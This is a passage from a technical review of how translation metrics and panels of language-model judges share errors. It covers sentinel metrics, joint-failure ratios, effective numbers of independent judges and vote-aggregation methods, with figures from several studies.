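Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, come closer to identifying a common error. They built the three "sentinel" metrics mentioned earlier, each of which takes only one input, either the source, the reference or the candidate translation. All three used XLM-R large and were trained on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2022, with the same squared-error objective as many ordinary metrics.

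The candidate-only sentinel can measure a translation's fluency but not its accuracy. It still ranked tenth of 33 at the segment level in the 2023 WMT metrics competition, with an average score of 0.626, slightly ahead of COMET and BLEURT-20 (both 0.622). The next table compares four leading metrics with the source-only sentinel and with human ratings, using all the Chinese-to-English translations together.

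| Metric | Backbone | Correlation with source-only sentinel | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET ensemble | XLM-R | 0.750 | 0.650 |
| xCOMET ensemble without references | XLM-R | 0.736 | 0.647 |
| MetricX-23 | mT5 | 0.690 | 0.625 |
| MetricX-23 without references | mT5 | 0.712 | 0.647 |

All four metrics agreed more closely with the sentinel, a program that had not seen the translations, than with the people who had read them. The two xCOMET metrics share a backbone family with the sentinel, but their correlations with it are only about 0.04 higher on average than those of the MetricX metrics. Most of the agreement must therefore come from something else, most likely the WMT ratings and the shared training objective.

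Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities probably raised the correlations. Some of the agreement is also legitimate, since difficult sources tend to receive worse translations. Noise in the human ratings also lowers the figures in the last column. But they found at least one pattern that differences in translation quality don't explain. The xCOMET ensemble almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although human raters judged many of these perfect or nearly so.

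When Perrella and colleagues changed the competition's correlation calculation to compare only translations of the same source, the source-only sentinel dropped to the bottom of the ranking, as it should. GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 and has no training on WMT ratings, rose from seventh place to joint first for Chinese-to-English. This would be expected if the trained metrics had learned shortcuts from the ratings, but GEMBA-MQM also has a different backbone and design, which could also explain its rise.

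### Shared data and shared models in classification

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested both kinds of sharing outside text evaluation. They were concerned with people whom every automated system fails, such as a job applicant rejected by every employer's software. For $k$ systems, their measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent:

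$$H=\frac{P(\text{all }k\text{ systems fail})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{system }i\text{ fails})}$$

A value of 1 means the metrics fail together no more often than expected by chance. In the earlier example of two metrics that both struggle with hard segments, 34 joint failures against an expected 14 would give a value of about 2.4.

To test the effect of shared data, Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers for different tasks on records about the same kinds of people. In one dataset, one classifier predicted whether a person's loan was good or bad, and another predicted whether the loan exceeded a certain amount. The classifiers trained either on the same people's records or on separate random samples of equal size. With some exceptions, sharing records produced more joint failures across three datasets and four types of classifier. Each classifier's error rate was nearly the same in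 both conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The results for shared pretrained models were less consistent. Bommasani and colleagues trained classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, and others had the same architecture but started from random weights. The researchers expected the classifiers built on CLIP to fail together more often, but those trained from scratch did. The researchers suggest that the classifiers without pretraining picked up peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, the only data they had seen, while CLIP's much broader pretraining prevented this. A shared pretrained model can therefore reduce joint failures if the alternative is to learn everything from one small dataset.

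How a classifier used CLIP also mattered. Training only a final layer on CLIP's fixed vectors led to more joint failures than fine-tuning the whole network. The same was true of RoBERTa on four text classification tasks, where joint failures were measured for groups of texts instead of individuals. Fine-tuning less than 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters, however, gave results similar to full fine-tuning. The number of weights two models still share after fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they fail.

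BERTScore keeps its encoder fixed, while COMET's training updates most of its encoder. By analogy with the results of Bommasani and colleagues, an encoder's blind spots might persist more often in metrics like BERTScore. But their study did not compare different pretrained models, and its classifiers performed different tasks, whereas translation metrics are all meant to measure the same thing.

### The missing experiment for translation metrics

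To separate the two causes, researchers could build metrics from every combination of at least two backbones and two sets of ratings. For example, they might use COMET's design with XLM-R large and with a multilingual encoder of similar size, and train each separately on each set of ratings. They would keep the objective, code and inputs the same. Training each combination with five random seeds would give 20 metrics and show how much their errors vary by chance.

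If researchers split WMT's ratings at random, both halves would contain the same raters' habits, including any leniency towards fluent mistranslations. Metrics trained on separate halves would then share that bias, and the experiment would understate the effect of the ratings. A better second set would come from different raters working under different instructions and on other kinds of text.

The variance model shows how to read the results. Suppose a metric's error variance of 0.75 consists of 0.20 from the backbone, 0.15 from the ratings, 0.15 from difficulties common to all the metrics and 0.25 of its own. The errors of two metrics would then correlate as follows:

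| What the two metrics share | Shared error variance | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone and ratings | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Backbone only | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Ratings only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Sharing a backbone raises the correlation by 0.27, whether or not the metrics also share ratings. In a real experiment, the increase might depend on whether they share ratings. For example, a weakness in how XLM-R represents numbers might matter only if the training ratings include few examples of wrong numbers, as Amrhein and Sennrich's retraining of COMET suggests. Comparing published metrics cannot reveal such an interaction because the metrics don't cover all four combinations of shared or different backbones and shared or different ratings.

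No published study appears to have done this for translation metrics, although it would take fairly little computing time. Zouhar and colleagues needed about ten hours on a single graphics processor for one pass through the direct assessments and one hour for a pass through the MQM ratings. At that rate, 20 metrics would take about 220 hours. WMT's 2025 data could supply the human ratings for measuring the errors. A smaller version of the experiment could use the 15 pretrained T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues have released. Because those models were trained on English text, they would suit metrics that compare an English translation with an English reference.

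As well as measuring error correlations on existing translations, researchers would need to select translations with each metric, score them with the other 19 and have people rate them, because optimisation can make a rare shared error common. If metrics that share the selecting metric's backbone overrated these translations more than metrics that share its training ratings, the backbone would be the more important source of shared error under optimisation.

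## Panels of large language models as judges

Evaluation is moving from small trained encoders to large language models prompted to judge text, such as GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were used with the GEMBA prompt in WMT's 2025 preliminary ranking. These models don't need to be trained on ratings first, and the same one can judge translations, summaries or chatbot answers. In WMT's 2025 and 2026 results, such judges matched human ratings better than the XLM-R metrics.

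Large language models used as judges are also built on pretrained models, but each company pretrains its own, with its own tokeniser and choice of text. People who combine judges from several companies into a panel therefore expect them to make different mistakes, which a majority vote would correct. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024 and reported that several smaller models from different families outperformed one large judge. If judges from different companies still make the same mistakes, a shared pretrained model can't be the only cause.

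### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli tested nine models from seven families. Two came from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The sentences came from ChaosNLI, a collection with 100 human labels for every item. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of its three parts, called MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. (AlphaNLI has a different task, which is to choose the better of two explanations for a sequence of events.)

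On MNLI, the main dataset, the mean error correlation of 0.39 mentioned earlier made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, which would almost never happen if they were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

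Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the answers more random left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Some judges made the panel worse. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors correlated at 0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's, the majority vote would have been 1.3 points more accurate.

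Kohli's corresponding figure for people, 5.79 effective votes, comes from a simulation that drew ten labels for each item at random from the 100 that annotators had given. The simulation makes raters independent once the item is fixed, so the fall from 10 to 5.79 comes entirely from some items being harder than others. The figure implies an error correlation of 0.08, at which nine raters would be worth about 5.5 votes. The same annotators also defined the right answers, so an error that most of them made would not count as a mistake. The figure is a useful baseline for difficulty, but it probably makes people look better than they are.

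### What independent judges would have scored

To find out how much accuracy the panel lost through shared errors, Kohli built a null model, a simulation of the same judges without any dependence beyond difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and group, count how often the judge gives each answer when the correct label is entailment, neutral or contradiction.
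3. For each item, draw each judge's vote at random from those frequencies, independently of the other judges.
4. Take the majority vote, and repeat 10,000 times.

Suppose a judge mistakes 20% of the neutral items in the hardest group for contradictions. Its simulated counterpart makes this mistake equally often but on a random 20% of those items, whereas real judges tend to make it on the same items as each other. The simulated panel reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI, 22 points above the real panel. Allowing for the three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap, and using ten levels raised the share to 13.5%.

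Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for language models, though. A sentence pair with an unusual construction might be easy for people but hard for every model, and the null model would count those failures as unexplained dependence. The 22 points therefore include an unknown amount of difficulty that affects only models. Estimating difficulty from the models' own failures could instead hide the shared errors, as Jo and colleagues showed.

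Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by counting the votes differently. Dawid–Skene, a standard method for combining annotators' labels, estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone. The other two methods weight judges by their accuracy or by how their errors correlate, so they require some correct answers. The last column of the table comes from RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses to a prompt.

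| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

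Weighting by error correlation closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI result worse. The other two methods never closed more than 11%. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could do much better with only about two effective votes. That conclusion is too strong, because the effective number describes an equally weighted panel, and unequal weights can sometimes extract more information from the same judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proposes a method that models the dependence between judges directly. But no weighting can correct an item on which every judge gives the same wrong answer.

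The comparison with the best single judge is also a little unfair to the panel, because identifying the best judge requires the correct answers.

### Disputable labels and newer models

The ChaosNLI items are unusual because their "correct" label is often disputable. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80% of the annotators chose. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had a "correct" label that fewer than half the annotators had chosen. If the "correct" label is wrong, every competent judge appears to make the same error, just as noise in a human rating can look like an error that two metrics share.

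Two of Kohli's checks suggest that disputed labels are not the whole explanation. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items with high agreement, and only 1.99 on RewardBench, which has a fixed right answer for each pair. RewardBench is also closer to the evaluation of generated text, since the judges compare two responses. The panel scored 92.7% on RewardBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 95.5%.

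Kohli's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on ChaosNLI with 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. The effective number was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI. Each was lower than Kohli's figure for the same dataset, even though the panel had more than three times as many judges.

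The newer judges did not match the majority label more often on MNLI either, averaging 66% compared with about 68% for Kohli's nine. Since the newer models are much stronger at most tasks, many of their apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the annotators.

Li and colleagues also used a standard that does not require a single correct label. They compared the proportions of the panel's votes with those of the human labels, and calculated how many randomly chosen people would match the human proportions equally well. The panel was equivalent to 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. They estimate that adding unlimited similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. Treating disagreement as legitimate therefore makes the panel look somewhat better, but it is still equivalent to far fewer than 32 independent opinions.

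Not all such figures are comparable. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that a pool of 13 judges is equivalent to at most 2.0 effective judges on one kind of data and 1.4 on another. It calculates these limits from correlations between the judges' scores rather than their errors, so they understate the number of independent errors.

### The same wrong answers in 350 models

Multiple-choice questions avoid some of the problems with disputed labels, and they let researchers check whether two models chose the same wrong answer or only missed the same question. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options and random guessing would give 13%. Random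 guessing is an easy baseline to exceed because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most often when wrong. The table gives the change in this agreement rate, in percentage points. The last row is the sum of their coefficients for a pair in which both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

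| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.5 |

On Helm, the accuracy of two models mattered far more to how often they gave the same wrong answer than whether they came from the same company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Models sold under different names may have more in common than their developers disclose.

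Shared mistakes also distort a judge's scores. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model is right on 60, of which 55 are among the judge's 80. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model is right on 5 and wrong on 15. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 9 of those 15, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 answers correct, four too many. If it matched the judge on only 5, as random guessing would predict, the judge would give the correct score of 60.

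In the Helm data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Using a judge's own answers as the answer key is a crude way to simulate judging, since a model asked to assess an answer might recognise a mistake it would have made itself. The corresponding risk in translation is that a judge accepts a mistranslation because it would have translated the sentence the same way.

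### How much a different company helps

Kohli's correlations allow a rough estimate of how much a panel gains by using models from different companies. On MNLI, the two same-company pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. A panel of nine would be equivalent to 2.0 independent votes if every pair were correlated at the same-company level, and 2.2 if every pair were correlated at the cross-company average. On RewardBench the gap in correlation was larger (0.11), and the same calculation gives 1.7 and 2.0 votes. The three most strongly correlated pairs on MNLI all came from different companies.

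Two models from one company need not share pretrained weights, so this is not a direct test of a shared backbone. Repeated votes from a single model are closer to a direct test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among votes from the same Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for a MiniMax model. With the smallest Qwen3 model, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Although the tasks differ, these correlations are much higher than the 0.39 between models from different companies, so using a different model probably does remove a good deal of shared error. But a correlation of 0.39 still limits a panel of any size to 2.6 effective votes.

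Replacing XLM-R with another backbone may therefore reduce the errors that translation metrics share without making the metrics independent. The remaining overlap could come from similar pretraining text, similar training methods, or inputs that are hard for every model. None of the panel experiments separated these causes or included translation scoring.

### Panels built for diversity

Several 2026 experiments mixed model families and still found little independence between judges. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge were more alike than those of two Qwen judges of different sizes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked judges to predict the outcomes of A/B tests, in which a company shows users two versions of something and measures which does better. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed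 with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes, and panels that took eight votes from each of two judges did no better than panels that used a single judge.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the common practice of confirming one judge's conclusion with a judge from another company. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses. Among comparisons where all three had a clear preference, inexpensive judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time. The expected rate was 3.5% if each judge's disagreements with the user were independent of the others'. But each comparison had only one user's vote, and an unusual vote makes all three judges look wrong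 at once.

Averaging over many votes reduces that noise. For 23 pairs of chatbots, users' votes clearly showed which chatbot was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each got 22 of the 23 right and were wrong about the same pair, so requiring them to agree did not remove the error. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only 7. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only 8 pairs, of which 7 were right. As Han and Kim point out, a developer without human votes cannot tell which of these situations applies.

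Other results are more favourable to mixed panels. In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), a panel of models from different families answered 91.9% of legal questions correctly by vote, compared with 87.2% for the best panel made from one model with three prompts. The mixed panel had nine votes and the other had three, so the panels differed in size as well as in model family.

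*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) compared two panels of three judges that checked whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as a colour. Three judges from different model families, all given the same prompt, scored 91.8%, while one family given three different prompts scored 89.9%. The full panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every single judge. An expert checked 100 of its unanimous verdicts and overturned none.

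This task is more clear-cut than ChaosNLI because the description usually determines the answer. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated, since Scarinci and colleagues accepted most labels without human review whenever the panel confirmed them. Still, the result shows that a panel with a low effective number can be useful. Even two or three votes' worth of information can correct occasional mistakes if the judges are about equally good.

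A panel of language models often fails to beat its best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models and had each trio vote on test questions. The vote beat the trio's best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of trios on the three tests. In every trio, some member was right on a question that the best one got wrong, but the other two outvoted a correct best member about three times as often as they corrected it. Common measures of diversity were a poor guide to choosing a trio, because a trio could score as diverse by containing weak models that made many mistakes.

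### Choosing judges by their errors

Measuring which judges fail together works better than counting the companies they come from. Li and colleagues compared random panels of nine judges with panels limited to one judge per company. They used a different effective size, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human labels were. On MNLI it was 3.38 for both kinds of panel, and on SNLI it rose only from 4.51 for random panels to 4.62 for the limited ones.

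They then took the most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges whose errors overlapped less. On SNLI, the seven most accurate judges included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first, and Qwen3.8-max, which ranked fourth. Replacing these two with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, ranked 30th and last, increased the panel's effective size by 52% and its accuracy by 1.1 points. Such swaps improved both measures in all eight cases they tried, but they chose and evaluated the panels on the same items, which probably exaggerates the gains. The method also requires human labels, which panels are meant to reduce the need for.

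Another remedy is to give the judges more information. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) altered numbers or names in true statements and asked three small judges, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whether the statements were true. It reports joint failures on the altered statements that a stronger model, GPT-4o, could detect.

| Altered item | All three accepted it | Expected if independent | With a trusted reference |
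|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 15.9% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Name | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0% |

COMET also penalises wrong numbers and names too little, but probably for a different reason. It does so even with access to the source and the reference, whereas these judges relied only on their own knowledge. Their unanimous mistakes disappeared once they could compare the statement with a reliable text.

Using larger models did not reduce unanimous mistakes. On 190 false scientific claims, a panel of larger models from the same three families unanimously accepted 21, while the panel of small models unanimously accepted 10. Giving the small judges the abstract of the relevant paper reduced their unanimous mistakes from 10 to none. Their individual errors also became much rarer, but were still correlated at 0.11.
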